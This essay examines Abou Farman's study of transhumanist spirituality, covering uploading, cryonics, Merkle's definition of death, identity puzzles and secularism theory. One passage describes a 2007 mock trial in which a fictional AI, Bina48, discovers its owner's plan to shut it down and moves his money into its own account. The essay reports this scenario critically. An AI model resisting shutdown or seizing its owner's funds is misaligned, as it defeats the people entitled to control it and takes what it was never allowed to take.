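# Abou Farman's "Mind out of Place": transhumanist spirituality and mind uploading

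## The article, its author and the movement it studies

The anthropologist Abou Farman published "Mind out of Place: Transhuman Spirituality" in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* in 2019 (volume 87, issue 1, pages 57–80). The article examines transhumanism, a movement to overcome human physical and mental limits through technology. Most transhumanists consider themselves secular and scientific in outlook, yet some have adopted the words "religion" and "spirituality" for their own groups and goals. Farman traces this to secularism, which is meant to contain religion and perhaps one day replace it, but keeps generating religion and spirituality as its own effect. He treats transhumanism as a technoscientific case of that process. He asks what new groups, loyalties and kinds of person are emerging where religion, science and technology meet, rather than whether transhumanism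 is a religion.

Farman uses "secularism" to mean the arrangement that defines what counts as religion and confines it to its own domain, rather than in the everyday sense of a lack of religious belief or the separation of church and state. It works largely through assumptions that people do not notice they hold. In *Towards a Post-Secular Aesthetics* (2013), an essay for the art journal e-flux, he called the secular a "background code" and gave brain death as an example. Doctors and courts can declare a person dead while machines keep the body alive for its organs, so a body may outlast its person. But anyone who talks of a person outlasting the body sounds to secular people as if they are religious or have something wrong with their brain. An atheist who hopes to survive as data on a computer therefore goes against an assumption that most atheists help to maintain.

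The people Farman studied also use the terms "immortalism" and "cryonics." Immortalism is the view that death can and should be defeated by science and technology. Cryonics is the storage of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonicists tend to avoid the word "dead" and call the people in storage "patients."

### From Huxley to Silicon Valley

In *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry on the movement's history, Farman (2022) credits the British biologist Julian Huxley with coining the word in a 1957 essay. Huxley, an atheist who believed in eugenics, was the first president of the British Humanist Association and the first director of UNESCO. He opens the essay by saying that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe "is becoming conscious of itself" in a few human beings, and that humanity is responsible for realizing the possibilities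 of the rest of the world. Huxley said a lot about future technology elsewhere, but in this essay he leaves out machines and calls for "techniques of spiritual development" in pursuit of a fuller inner life.

Huxley, who held office in a humanist organization, used spiritual vocabulary in the essay that gave the movement its name. Farman finds two tensions in the essay that transhumanists have never resolved. It makes humans responsible for their own future but also has them serve a cosmic destiny that goes beyond them. It also treats consciousness as a product of matter while describing it in terms that people usually call spiritual. It is hard to say how much later transhumanists owe directly to Huxley, because the next person to take up the word "transhuman" didn't mention him.

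Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, began thinking about death and the power of science while in hospital with a wound from the Second World War. In 1948 he published a science fiction story about freezing and immortality. In the 1960s he argued for the idea in a nonfiction book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he first published at his own expense and then with the publisher Doubleday, after the writer Isaac Asimov had approved the idea. The book was translated into eleven languages and Ettinger appeared on Johnny Carson's television show, but hardly anyone volunteered to be frozen. The book already suggested that a person might continue after biological death in some artificial form, and its 1972 successor, *Man into Superman*, introduced the terms "transhuman" and "transhumanity". By 1989 Ettinger was writing of a break in history, with humanity and mortality on one side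 and transhumanity and immortality on the other.

Cryonics never attracted many people, but it gave people with unusual ideas about the future something to do and somewhere to meet. Space enthusiasts, biologists, physicists, science fiction writers and computer scientists all took part at some point. Established scientists avoided it. The Society for Cryobiology, whose members study the preservation of living matter at low temperature, refuses membership to anyone engaged in "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, quotes this rule as an example of how scientists police the boundaries of their field.

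A second source of the movement is Fereidoun Esfandiary, an author from an Iranian family who had lost faith in Cold War politics and renamed himself FM-2030. In *Upwingers* (1973) he proposed replacing earthly politics with a cosmic one, and in *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he promised limitless energy, food and joy. He taught at the New School and at UCLA. Since July 2000 his body has been in storage at Alcor, the main American cryonics company.

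The movement proper took shape in California in the late 1980s. Max More, a British doctoral student in Los Angeles who had changed his name from O'Connor, and a man who called himself Tom Morrow launched a journal and an institute, both named Extropy. They meant the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Their followers, the Extropians, talked about enhancement and about control over biology, the brain and matter in general, and many present-day immortalists trace their first excitement to those gatherings. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now called Humanity+. It held conferences, issued declarations, published a journal and surveyed its members about their beliefs.

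The movement later attracted money from the technology industry. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, took up the transhumanist label and paid for research against ageing. Google hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the movement's best-known forecaster of machine intelligence, and set up the California Life Company (Calico) to work on ageing. Farman (2019) puts Calico's budget at 1.5 billion dollars in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, which appeared in a journal of medical anthropology a few months after "Mind out of Place".

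### Farman among the immortalists

Farman began his research well before most of this money arrived. His faculty page, The New School's *Abou Farman*, lists him as an associate professor of anthropology in New York with a 2012 doctorate from the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. He is also an artist, half of the duo caraballo-farman, and now works with indigenous organizations in the Peruvian Amazon.

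Farman's doctoral dissertation, *Secular immortal* (Farman Farmaian, 2012), submitted under his longer surname, contains much of his later argument. It studied American groups that pursue immortality or radically longer lives through cryonics, the biology of ageing or artificial intelligence. The library's record lists as a contributor Talal Asad, the anthropologist most closely associated with the study of secularism as a form of power. Farman argued that secular politics and law depend on categories such as life, death and personhood, and that scientific materialism cannot settle what these are. Immortalism attracts people partly because it offers the prospect of dealing with such matters within science. The 2019 article's thesis is close to this argument.

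Farman had already presented the spiritual side of the argument in late May 2011, in a paper on what he called "informatic futurists" at a Columbia University conference on non-institutional spirituality. Cimino (2011) reported on the paper in *Transhumanism*, for readers interested in religious trends. Farman's term covered transhumanists, enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and "singularitarians", who expect a superintelligence to replace the human mind. He said that they all picture the universe as made of information, and that they borrow from religion and spirituality but also see themselves as competitors of the traditional faiths.

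Two years later, Farman (2013) wrote about bodies and the law in *Speculative Matter*. The article examines neuropreservation, the form of cryonics in which only the head or brain is stored. Cryonicists are secular people who respect science, yet they keep coming into conflict with secular doctors and courts over who is dead. The journal picked out this sentence for classroom discussion on its companion page, Cultural Anthropology's *Speculative Matter*: "Cryonics avoids the ghost of survival after death by eliminating death itself".

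"Mind out of Place" moves from that quarrel within the secular world to the border between the secular and the spiritual. In the encyclopedia entry, Farman groups the 2013 article with his 2020 book, *On Not Dying: Secular Immortality in the Age of Technoscience*, as studies of personhood in suspension, and lists the 2019 article separately under transhuman spiritualities. The book's contents list suggests that it covers both subjects, with chapters on suspension and "deanimation" and another on "the mind of the cosmos". The book also echoes the article's title. Langford reports in a review, *Biopolitics In Extremis*, that Farman calls minds "matter out of place" for secular theorists such as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, in that minds do not fit where these theorists say everything must go.

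Farman spent time with the people he wrote about, interviewed them and read their books. On 10 December 2007 he attended a mock trial at the Florida headquarters of Terasem, a transhumanist group that uses spiritual language. A real judge presided over the case, in which a fictional amputee sued a fictional artificial intelligence for ten million dollars. The witnesses included Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Max More. When the judge ruled that the machine was a person, the audience cheered, and Farman noticed that no one had shown any concern for the amputee. He also visited a neuroscientist's laboratory to look at images of brain slices, and interviewed the director of a company that prepares people for cryonic storage. She told him that she did not consider the people in her care dead, only "very sick and very unconscious". Farman describes himself as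 generally critical of transhumanist ideas.

Observation of this kind is good at showing how ideas connect in people's lives. A questionnaire would have missed the cheer, and the tone in which a trained biologist speaks of a frozen body as a coma patient. A catalogue summary of the book under its working title, *Secular Immortal*, describes it as part history, part philosophical anthropology and part ethnography, and mentions funeral homes, insurance companies and lawyers among the institutions it draws on. Langford thinks the ethnography is by far the least prominent of the three. She reads the book as mainly an analysis of secular views of death, in which the immortalists mostly represent intellectual positions. This matters for anyone who wants to generalize, because a position can be fully worked out and important to the history of ideas with only two dozen adherents.

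Farman describes American transhumanism, and his findings may not hold for the movement elsewhere. *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review in Public Books, counts him among the first anthropologists to take transhumanists seriously and discusses his book alongside Anya Bernstein's study of Russian transhumanists. The Russians have their own tradition, which goes back to a nineteenth-century Orthodox librarian who wanted to use science to resurrect the dead. They are often openly spiritual and often collectivist.

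### How many transhumanists are secular?

Farman's thesis is interesting only if the transhumanist movement is largely secular. If most transhumanists were churchgoers, their spiritual language would need no special theory, since they would have brought it from church. Fieldwork cannot show whether the movement is secular, because it does not measure how common a belief is.

In the 2011 paper Farman cited surveys in which atheists and agnostics made up between 72 and 85 percent of the membership of his informatic futurist groups. Cimino, who reported these figures, did not name the surveys. The best documented count from those years, a WTA survey of its members in 2004 and 2005, is lower. It received more than 1,100 replies, a little under half of them from the United States. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, reports that 62 percent were secular (30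 percent atheist, 16 percent agnostic, 9 percent secular humanist and 7 percent some other philosophy without a god). Another 24 percent were religious or spiritual, and 14 percent chose neither or did not know.

Atheists and agnostics in the strict sense thus come to 46 percent, far below Farman's range. Leaving out the undecided gives a figure near the lower end, because the secular 62 percent are 72 percent of the remaining 86. Farman's figure may have come from this calculation, but that is a guess, and it would mean counting secular humanists as atheists or agnostics. Nothing in the WTA's results comes near the upper end of 85 percent.

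Other answers in the same research support Farman's argument more than the headline figure does. Ninety-three percent said they expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention or grace. If the same people answered both questions, most of the 24 percent who called themselves religious or spiritual must have agreed (at least 17 of the 24 percentage points), whatever they meant by "spiritual". Support for the movement's particular aims was a little weaker. Eighty percent thought it would be good to live for hundreds of years, and 78 percent would consider uploading their minds to a computer if nothing else could keep them conscious.

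A later poll supports Farman's numbers but is weaker evidence. In June 2012 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Hughes directed, reported that 70.66 percent of its readers were atheists or agnostics. Smith (2012), a critic of the movement, reproduced the breakdown as proof of the movement's materialism. The poll was too small to justify two decimal places, since all the percentages fit a total of 167 answers, 100 of them from atheists, 18 from agnostics and 18 from Christians. The respondents were readers of a website and not necessarily transhumanists.

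At the other extreme is the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which had 120 members at the end of 2010. Its own survey reported that 77 percent were theists and 77 percent belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). The obvious explanation for these people's spiritual language, that they are religious, is the right one. They are too few to change the overall picture, but they are a reason to ask where any transhumanist who talks about spirit learned to do so.

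None of these surveys drew a random sample. People who answer a members' questionnaire are the keen ones, and they are unusual in other ways too. In the WTA's third survey, 90 percent of respondents were men, according to the summary in Reynolds (2008), *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, written when the survey was released. The poll in Pellissier (2012), *Transhumanists*, was larger, with 818 responses collected over nine days in July 2012, but anyone who came across the questionnaire could fill it in, and Terasem had paid for it.

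The safest reading is that a clear majority of organized transhumanists in the 2000s were secular and about a quarter were not. That is enough to support Farman's puzzle, though the puzzle is milder than his own figures suggested. The counts describe a movement of associations and mailing lists. They all date from 2012 or earlier, before *Time* ran a cover asking whether Google could solve death, and they leave out the people who have since picked up transhumanist ideas while working in Silicon Valley.

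## Mind as information: uploading and the person without a body

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or some other non-biological platform. Most respondents to the WTA's survey were willing to consider it as a last resort. Farman reconstructs the reasoning behind it in his encyclopedia entry, and *Health beyond the carbon barrier* adds detail. In outline it goes:

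1. Information can capture all matter, including the brain.
2. Information can move from one medium to another.
3. A person is a pattern of information, whatever material carries it.
4. A person can therefore continue in a different material.

The entry distinguishes a strong claim, that matter consists of information, from a weak one, that information can describe any piece of matter completely. The strong claim leads many transhumanists to a story about the purpose of the universe, but uploading needs only the weak one. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who worked on cryonics and nanotechnology, estimated how big such a description of a brain would be. In a 1994 article for *Cryonics* magazine, he allowed 100 bits for the position of each atom and, cautiously, ten atoms of memory for each bit. A memory holding the position of every atom in a brain would then be about a thousand times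 the brain's volume, or somewhat more than a cubic metre. Nobody can build that memory or take the measurements to fill it, but Merkle argued that no law of physics rules it out.

The entry barely discusses the claim that a person is a pattern, moving almost directly from the idea that information can be moved to the idea that minds can be. The roboticist Hans Moravec made that claim in a 1988 book, which Merkle quotes on his web page *Information-Theoretic Death*: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." Moravec called this view "pattern-identity" and contrasted it with "body-identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as the body's material does.

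The argument joins two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, substrate independence, is that a mind depends on a pattern or process rather than on the material that carries it. A conscious computer would be good evidence for this even if it resembled no particular person. The second is that a particular person survives uploading, so that if Anna's brain is scanned, Anna herself wakes up in the machine. Someone could accept that the machine has a mind and sincerely remembers Anna's childhood, and still think that Anna died in the scanner.

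Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist whose brain slices Farman went to see, would take that risk. He is a member of Alcor but thinks cryonics is very unlikely to work. He would rather have technicians fix his brain in resin, slice it and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. This would destroy the brain, but he hopes a computer could use the resulting image to reconstruct and restart it.

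### Dead in law but not by Merkle's criterion

Merkle also gave immortalists a definition of death to go with the argument. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he defined a person as dead if the brain structures that encode memory and personality have been so disrupted that recovering them is impossible even in principle. He called this information-theoretic death. A person is not dead if someone could in principle infer memory and personality from what remains and so restore the person to a working state. Cryonicists welcomed the idea because, as Farman explains, they were unhappy with legal and medical definitions that depended on what doctors could currently do.

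The following example combines two cases from Merkle's page. A woman in hospital has asked doctors not to resuscitate her, and her heart stops. A doctor pronounces her legally dead, although the staff might have been able to revive her. A cryonics team pumps a chemical fixative through her brain, adds antifreeze and cools it to −135 °C, so that it turns glassy without forming ice. Researchers have done this with rabbit and pig brains, and one of them said that the method preserves all the synaptic detail. The woman's brain tissue is dead, but by Merkle's criterion she is not dead if some future technology could read her memories and character from the brain's structure. That will still be true in a hundred years if the brain stays cold. If her family had cremated her instead, she would be dead by both the legal standard and Merkle's.

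The difference can matter before death too. In 1989 Thomas Donaldson, who had brain cancer, asked the California courts to let physicians hasten his death so he could have his brain preserved before it deteriorated further. Cryonicists start work only after a legal declaration of death, and by then the tumour might have destroyed what Donaldson wanted to save. Andrade and Campo Redondo argue in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* that anyone who accepts Merkle's criterion should call this "cryocide" rather than euthanasia.

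The weak point of the definition is the phrase "in principle". Nobody knows what future technology will be able to infer from damaged tissue, so no doctor can examine a stored brain and say whether its owner is dead. Merkle accepts that the verdict depends on a theory about the limits of technology, and adds that it would have to change if certain kinds of time travel proved possible. The definition mentions the brain, so Farman is not quite right that it has no biological terminology in it. But Merkle sets no biological condition on the restored person, who could be a robot or a program with the right memories.

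### Mindfiles and a mock trial

Terasem has a cheaper method that does not involve the physical brain. Its founder, Martine Rothblatt, is a lawyer and inventor who helped to pioneer satellite radio. She set up a project called CyBeRev or Lifenaut with William Sims Bainbridge, a social psychologist at the National Science Foundation. Members answer hundreds of questions about their beliefs, values, behaviour and self-image, and can add photographs, social media archives, medical reports and Amazon shopping lists. Terasem calls the collection a "mindfile" and hopes that software will one day turn it into a self-aware person. Meanwhile, it beams the files into space by satellite. Rothblatt told the audience in 2007 that members whose files were already light years away had achieved "a certain level of immortality".

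A mindfile records what a person has said and done, and Terasem's members have to assume that this is enough to rebuild the pattern behind it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and a few hundred questionnaire answers seem unlikely to make up the difference. Merkle's example of information-theoretic death is a heart attack followed by cremation, and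 he makes no exception for people who leave good records. Rothblatt has also signed up with Alcor for cryonic preservation.

The mock trial that Farman attended in December 2007 concerned the more general question of whether software can be a person. In the story, a veteran named Charlie Fairfax acquires an artificial intelligence called Bina48 to help him operate an artificial arm. With its help he wins ten million dollars in an online game, then plans to shut it down. Bina48, which has access to his data, discovers the plan and moves the money to its own PayPal account, so Fairfax sues. The judge asked whether Bina48 was competent to stand trial or whether this was like "suing a toaster oven". After hearing the experts, he ruled that it was a legal person with autonomy and awareness, so Fairfax could not simply dispose of it.

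The scenario partly settled the question in advance by giving Bina48 plans and a motive for staying switched on. The ruling also had no bearing on survival, because nobody was hoping to live on in the Bina48 of the story. Rothblatt had modelled a real robot of the same name on her partner, Bina, but the fictional one was a product that Fairfax had bought. Even a real court that reached the same verdict would have accepted only something close to substrate independence.

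A year later, Terasem's lawyers and their guests discussed personhood and the paperwork for death and revival. Anissimov (2008), in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons*, records Rothblatt's view that personhood should depend on intelligence and values rather than substrate. Lori Rhodes, who organized the event, proposed separate death certificates for "reversible" and "irreversible" cessation of life. She had also adapted her daughter's birth certificate into a certificate of revival, and suggested adding a B to the Social Security numbers of people in storage and an R once they were revived.

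### A rule that works in one direction

Rhodes's certificates would break the secular rule that a body can outlive its person but not the reverse. Farman's e-flux essay traces this rule to secular law, which defines a person as a conscious, rational being with a will and interests, and assigns rights to that being rather than to the organism. The law can therefore recognize brain death and treat a corporation as a person. Farman calls this a dualism without the soul. *Speculative Matter* places the frozen patient between secular rationalism and secular materialism. Roughly, a rationalist looks for the person in reason and consciousness, while a materialist expects to find only a body. Uploaders start from the law's separation of person and body and ask why a person should not also be able to outlive a body.

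There are exceptions even now. A will allows the dead to direct the living, and the legal rights of the dead are growing in the United States. Farman's example is Charles Whitmore, a hiker who asked for his ashes to be left on 315 peaks in southern Arizona. At the last count, members of his hiking club had reached 176. Mourners are also allowed to feel for a while that a dead relative is somehow present in the things left behind, but a counsellor is likely to treat the feeling as a disorder if it lasts too long.

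Doctors regularly see living bodies with no sign of a person, but nobody has ever met a person without a body, so the rule's asymmetry may reflect experience more than ideology. A supporter of uploading could reply that an upload would have a silicon body. On that view, uploading breaks the rule only if "body" means a biological body, and the disagreement is between materialists over which materials can carry a mind. Merkle takes this view, presenting his criterion as a consequence of "the standard Western scientific framework", in which a brain is a physical object and a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size.

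### Can a pattern be a mind?

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles thinks that uploaders have stopped being materialists without noticing. In Farman's summary, they treat the mind as information that can leave the brain, and so separate it from the matter in which it arises, much as Descartes did. He adds the related objection that a state in silicon cannot be the same as a state in a network of neurons and synapses, so attempts to reproduce consciousness will fail.

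The charge of dualism seems too quick. Descartes thought that a mind could exist without matter, while an uploader thinks that a mind always needs some material but can run on more than one kind, much as a tune needs an instrument but can be played on a piano or a violin. The point about silicon is harder to answer, because a tune sounds different on each instrument, and nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry belongs to the pattern. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a faithful emulation might have to include glial cells, hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules, among other things, and that only experiments can settle the question. If most of these matter, it may be impossible to make a good copy of a brain in anything but biological tissue.

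The philosopher David Roden points out that a difference between silicon and neurons would not stop computers from developing their own powerful and unpredictable mental states, along with new versions of personhood. He calls such a being "Human 2.0". This reply supports the possibility of minds in machines, but not the survival of the person uploaded. A dying person who pays for an upload wants to wake up, and would take little comfort in the possibility that somebody else will wake up instead.

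John Searle raised a deeper objection when he reviewed Kurzweil's work in *The New York Review of Books*, arguing that making computers more powerful is not the same as making them conscious. Farman notes that if Searle is right, there would be no posthuman case to make, which would rule out Roden's new minds as well as uploads. Merkle quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland, who took an opposing view in 1988. Churchland wrote that if machines came to simulate all our internal cognitive activities, denying that they were persons would be "nothing but a new form of racism". But this assumes that a complete simulation of thinking has everything that matters in a mind, which Searle denies.

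An upload's behaviour would not settle the argument. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The hybrid walked much like a real fly, but its creators learned nothing from it about either animal. A program that talked exactly like a dead person could be just as misleading.

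No human upload exists to test any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies, while the largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail measures about one cubic millimetre. In September 2026, after a new map of the male fly's nervous system had inspired videos of virtual flies playing computer games, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength.

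### Two copies

Even if uploading worked and the upload was conscious, an operator could run the same file twice. Bernard Williams raised a similar problem in the 1950s. He imagined a man who wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, then pointed out that the same thing could happen to the man's brother. They are two men, so they cannot both be Fawkes, and neither has the better claim. Two uploads of Anna are in the same position. If Anna were identical to each of them, they would be identical to each other, yet an operator could delete one and leave the other running. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to make someone the same person.

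Immortalists know about the problem. At the 2008 colloquium, Mike Perry, who looks after the patients at Alcor, asked what should happen if someone created a duplicate person by accident, and whether it would be acceptable to ask the duplicate to consent to being deleted. Anissimov records the questions but no answers.

One response is that Anna survives only if there is exactly one copy, but then her survival depends on whether a technician in another building has started a second machine, which seems to have nothing to do with her. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that what matters is continuity of memory and character rather than identity. Anna could have that continuity with two successors at once, even though she could not be identical to both. If Parfit is right, uploading could be about as good for Anna as ordinary survival, even if the upload were not the same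 person.

This is easier to believe when the original is gone. Hayworth's method would destroy the brain, but the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas and two colleagues have proposed sending tiny robots into a living brain to record the activity of every neuron and synapse without damaging it. After such a scan, Anna would get up and go home, still mortal. Few people in her place would agree to die that evening because the copy was running well. Merkle's criterion has the same problem if a stored scan counts as recoverable information, because Anna would then not count as dead even if a murderer shot her a week after her scan.

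Farman takes a different approach to copies in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, which tells the story of Roman Mazurenko, who died in a car accident in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran an artificial intelligence company, collected his chat records and fed more than eight thousand lines of text into a neural network. Some of his friends found the chatbot disturbing, while others wrote to it to grieve or ask for advice. Farman thinks it unhelpful to ask how good a copy the bot was. It was recognizable as Roman only to people who had chatted with him by phone, and he had already adapted to the kind of exchange that a program could learn from. This convincingly explains why the bot worked for his friends, but it doesn't help a person who signs up for uploading in order to go on living, because Mazurenko himself did not experience the conversations.

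### What Farman leaves open

Farman regards consciousness as an unsolved problem. He writes that none of these projects has proved that the mind is reducible to the brain, which mainstream brain-mapping projects also assume, or that algorithms are conscious. He studies what people build while these questions remain open. He calls things such as the frozen head "speculative matter" because their uncertain status gives people something to speculate about. Because of this uncertainty, cryonics companies keep patient files and guard the tanks, and Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation wants limited rights for people in storage, such as protection against medical malpractice. Farman describes an "ethos of suspension", in which people look after something now because of what it might become. An ethnographer can describe the tanks without deciding whether anybody is in them, but a person choosing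 between cryonics and cremation eventually has to take a position.

Farman's view of legal death is closer to Merkle's than one might expect. Merkle writes that death, as people ordinarily use the word, is a change in a patient's "standing within the group", and he wants to define it by a fact about the brain instead. Farman thinks that as long as nobody can identify consciousness in the body, when a person begins and ends will depend on social agreement. Merkle's criterion also depends on such agreement. A sufficiently good microscope might show whether the structures that store Anna's memories are intact, but people would still have to agree that memory and personality are what make her Anna.

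## How a secular movement comes to speak of spirit

Doctors and judges decide who counts as a person, though they cannot find consciousness in a body. Farman thinks this difficulty comes from what secularism took away, and he explains transhumanist spirituality in the same terms. His theory of secularism comes largely from Talal Asad, the anthropologist listed as a contributor to his dissertation. In *Formations of the Secular*, Asad (2003) asked what an anthropology of the secular might look like. In the e-flux essay, Farman credits Asad with arguing that the separation of church and state depends on certain assumptions, dispositions and ways of knowing. According to a student's notes on that book, Asad also held that secularism presupposes new concepts of religion, ethics and politics. For instance, a state that exempts religious bodies from tax needs a definition of religion to decide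 whether a club of Sunday meditators qualifies.

Farman writes in the abstract of "Mind out of Place" that secularism "keeps generating religion and spirituality", but does not explain how or name Asad there. Secularism could generate them by classification. If the secular rule is that a person cannot outlive the body, anyone who hopes to do so looks religious, whatever their reasons. Secularism could also generate them by taking away answers to questions that people keep asking. Farman's other writings describe both processes. The second needs more explanation because it has to account for what transhumanists say about themselves, not only what others call them.

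### What went with the soul

In *Response to Langford’s review of On Not Dying*, Farman writes that Enlightenment materialists insisted on eliminating the Christian soul, and with it the afterlife doctrines that depended on its survival. He calls this the "desouling of the world", a phrase adapted from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. But the word "soul" had covered many things, including will, awareness, reason, imagination and consciousness. These remained after materialists dropped the word, and they are hard to explain in terms of matter. Farman describes a "secular scramble for a soul substitute" that followed, in which "mind" and "consciousness" became the leading candidates.

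Belief in the afterlife also used to have practical effects. The historian Jacques Le Goff, whom Farman cites in the e-flux essay, described how the doctrine of purgatory allowed surviving relatives to intercede for the dead, so that a dead person still had unfinished business. People today may believe in heaven, but schools, courts and governments hardly ever act on that belief. Farman says that even believers do not plan what they will do in this world after they die.

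The third loss is cosmic purpose. As a result, according to the publisher's description of Farman's book, secular people must accept death yet extend life, and must find meaning in their lives while believing the universe has none.

Science has not found a replacement for the soul, since nobody can yet point to a cluster of matter and legitimately say, "Look, mind!" Some materialists respond that consciousness is an illusion or a by-product. Other secular thinkers have considered whether mind is a fundamental feature of the universe, and in the reply to Langford, Farman cites the philosophers David Chalmers and Thomas Nagel as examples. They are useful to his argument because they founded no church, and the unsolved problem of mind can evidently lead secular people to make large claims about the cosmos without religious vocabulary.

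Farman argues that transhumanism could become a self-conscious movement only after religion had lost its monopoly on ultimate questions. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki, in CASTAC's *After, and Before, Anthropos*, finds this convincing. Transhumanists accept the losses that came with secularism and offer technical replacements: a pattern of information for the soul, an upload or a frozen brain for the afterlife, and the growth of intelligence for cosmic purpose.

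This explanation is incomplete, because nearly everyone in a secular society has suffered the same losses and very few become transhumanists. Farman Farmaian's dissertation fills part of the gap by tracing immortalism to a particular combination of American histories and to a habit of expecting technology, instead of social change, to solve human problems. In the reply to Langford he adds that Silicon Valley was full of imported Eastern and New Age ideas. This makes the history more believable but weakens the claim that secularism generated the spirituality, since a programmer in 1990s California could have picked up the language of cosmic consciousness from the local culture.

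Langford, in her review of *On Not Dying*, raises a different objection. She thinks secularism inherited its idea of soulless matter from religions that place divinity outside the world and so leave the world itself short of spirit. On her account, immortalists also inherited the idea that a person can be separated from a body. Farman replies that Shipibo-Conibo healers he has worked with in Peru often talk of leaving their bodies and entering others, and explain this by knowledge gained from plants and the forest, without appeal to a transcendent god. His example shows that people can come to believe in a separable mind without such a religion, but it does not establish how the Californians came to believe in one.

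### New religions without the supernatural

Martine Rothblatt founded Terasem as a "transreligion" in 2004, inspired in part by Earthseed, a religion the novelist Octavia Butler invented for her fiction. Cannon (2019), in *Transfigurism*, reports that Terasem's creed holds that life has a purpose, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Rothblatt disavows mystical and supernatural explanations, but in the 2011 conference paper, Farman heard a New Age tone in her talk of revelation, unity and energy. He noticed that she uses spiritual language for ideas that go beyond science without contradicting it, such as the belief that technological progress has a definite direction and purpose. "God is technological" fits this pattern if "God" refers to something people may one day build rather than to their creator.

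Giulio Prisco, an Italian former physicist, is more willing to use the word "religion". He founded the Turing Church in 2010 and explained it by video link to a conference of Mormon transhumanists. In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, Prisco says that transhumanism is a religion, though not in a strict sense, because it has no supernatural beliefs. He says it can replace religion by offering many of the same benefits. The Turing Church's name refers to a principle from the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, which Prisco paraphrases as the idea that what one computer can do, another can also do. By this principle, a mind can move from one machine to another if brains are machines and minds are programs.

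Prisco thinks people turn to religion mainly because they fear death and miss those who have died. Living for ever answers only the fear. He reports that people often ask why they should want to go on living when their mother is dead, so he concludes that a successful religion must also offer resurrection. He has several suggestions for how future engineers might manage it:

- They could reconstruct a person from the data he or she left behind. Prisco has given Google permission to open his Gmail account in fifty years and use it to upload him, which he describes as half a joke.
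- They could copy the dead out of the past through microscopic wormholes in space and time, an idea he takes from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke and Stephen Baxter.
- If our world is already a computer simulation, whoever runs it could simply restore them.

The simulation idea makes Prisco's claim to have no supernatural beliefs somewhat harder to defend. He argues that the beings who run a simulation must obey the physical laws of their own world but could break those of ours, as a programmer can change the rules of a computer game. Miracles would then be possible, and he quotes the eighteenth-century bishop George Berkeley on the "supreme and wise spirit" in whose mind we live. A churchgoer might accept most of this, but Prisco's view remains secular because he insists that everything, including the spirit, is subject to some physical law somewhere.

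William Sims Bainbridge, the sociologist of religion who designed the questionnaires for Terasem's mindfiles, wanted new religions for strategic reasons. He called for "really aggressive, attractive space religions" that would meet people's emotional needs and drive out traditional ones. According to Cimino's report of the 2011 paper, Prisco later took up the idea and established the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which aimed to "permeate our universe with benign intelligence". Rothblatt and Bainbridge were founding members. Cannon describes the Turing Church, by contrast, as a minimal, open religion meant to complement older faiths.

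Such groups can be an effect of secularism even though their founders designed them on purpose. Bainbridge and Prisco both assume that religion has functions that something else could perform as well or better. This is a secular social scientist's idea of religion, and few people who pray would describe what they are doing in that way. Even Nick Bostrom, who denies that transhumanism is a religion, has used it. *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, an article by a Catholic critic, quotes him as saying that transhumanism might serve "a few of the same functions", such as giving people a sense of direction and purpose. Asad's theory fits these cases well because the founders needed a secular definition of religion before they could design a religion to fit it.

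The groups are small, however, and most transhumanists want nothing to do with them. Cannon, himself a religious transhumanist, agrees that most self-described transhumanists are secular, and adds that most religious ones have combined transhumanism with an existing faith. By 2017 the Mormon association had more than 700 members, and a Christian one, founded in 2015, had more than 400. Secularism is not needed to explain the religion of people who already had one. Farman's argument about loss and replacement therefore applies to the founders of new religions and, if it is to cover the whole movement, to the atheists, whose case depends on what they believe about the universe.

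### A universe that is going somewhere

Farman calls this belief informatic cosmology, the view that the universe, including the mind, is made of information that grows more complex and intelligent. The idea that information can describe any brain is enough for uploading, but the cosmology adds a history and a future for the universe. In this account, matter began in simple patterns and formed more complex ones, of which the human mind is the most complex so far. Humans made stone tools and eventually computers, which will become more intelligent than their makers. In his encyclopedia entry, Farman treats Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as the popular version. The "singularity" is science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that familiar expectations stop applying. After that, Kurzweil writes, our civilization will expand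 outward and turn "all the dumb matter and energy we encounter" into intelligent matter and energy.

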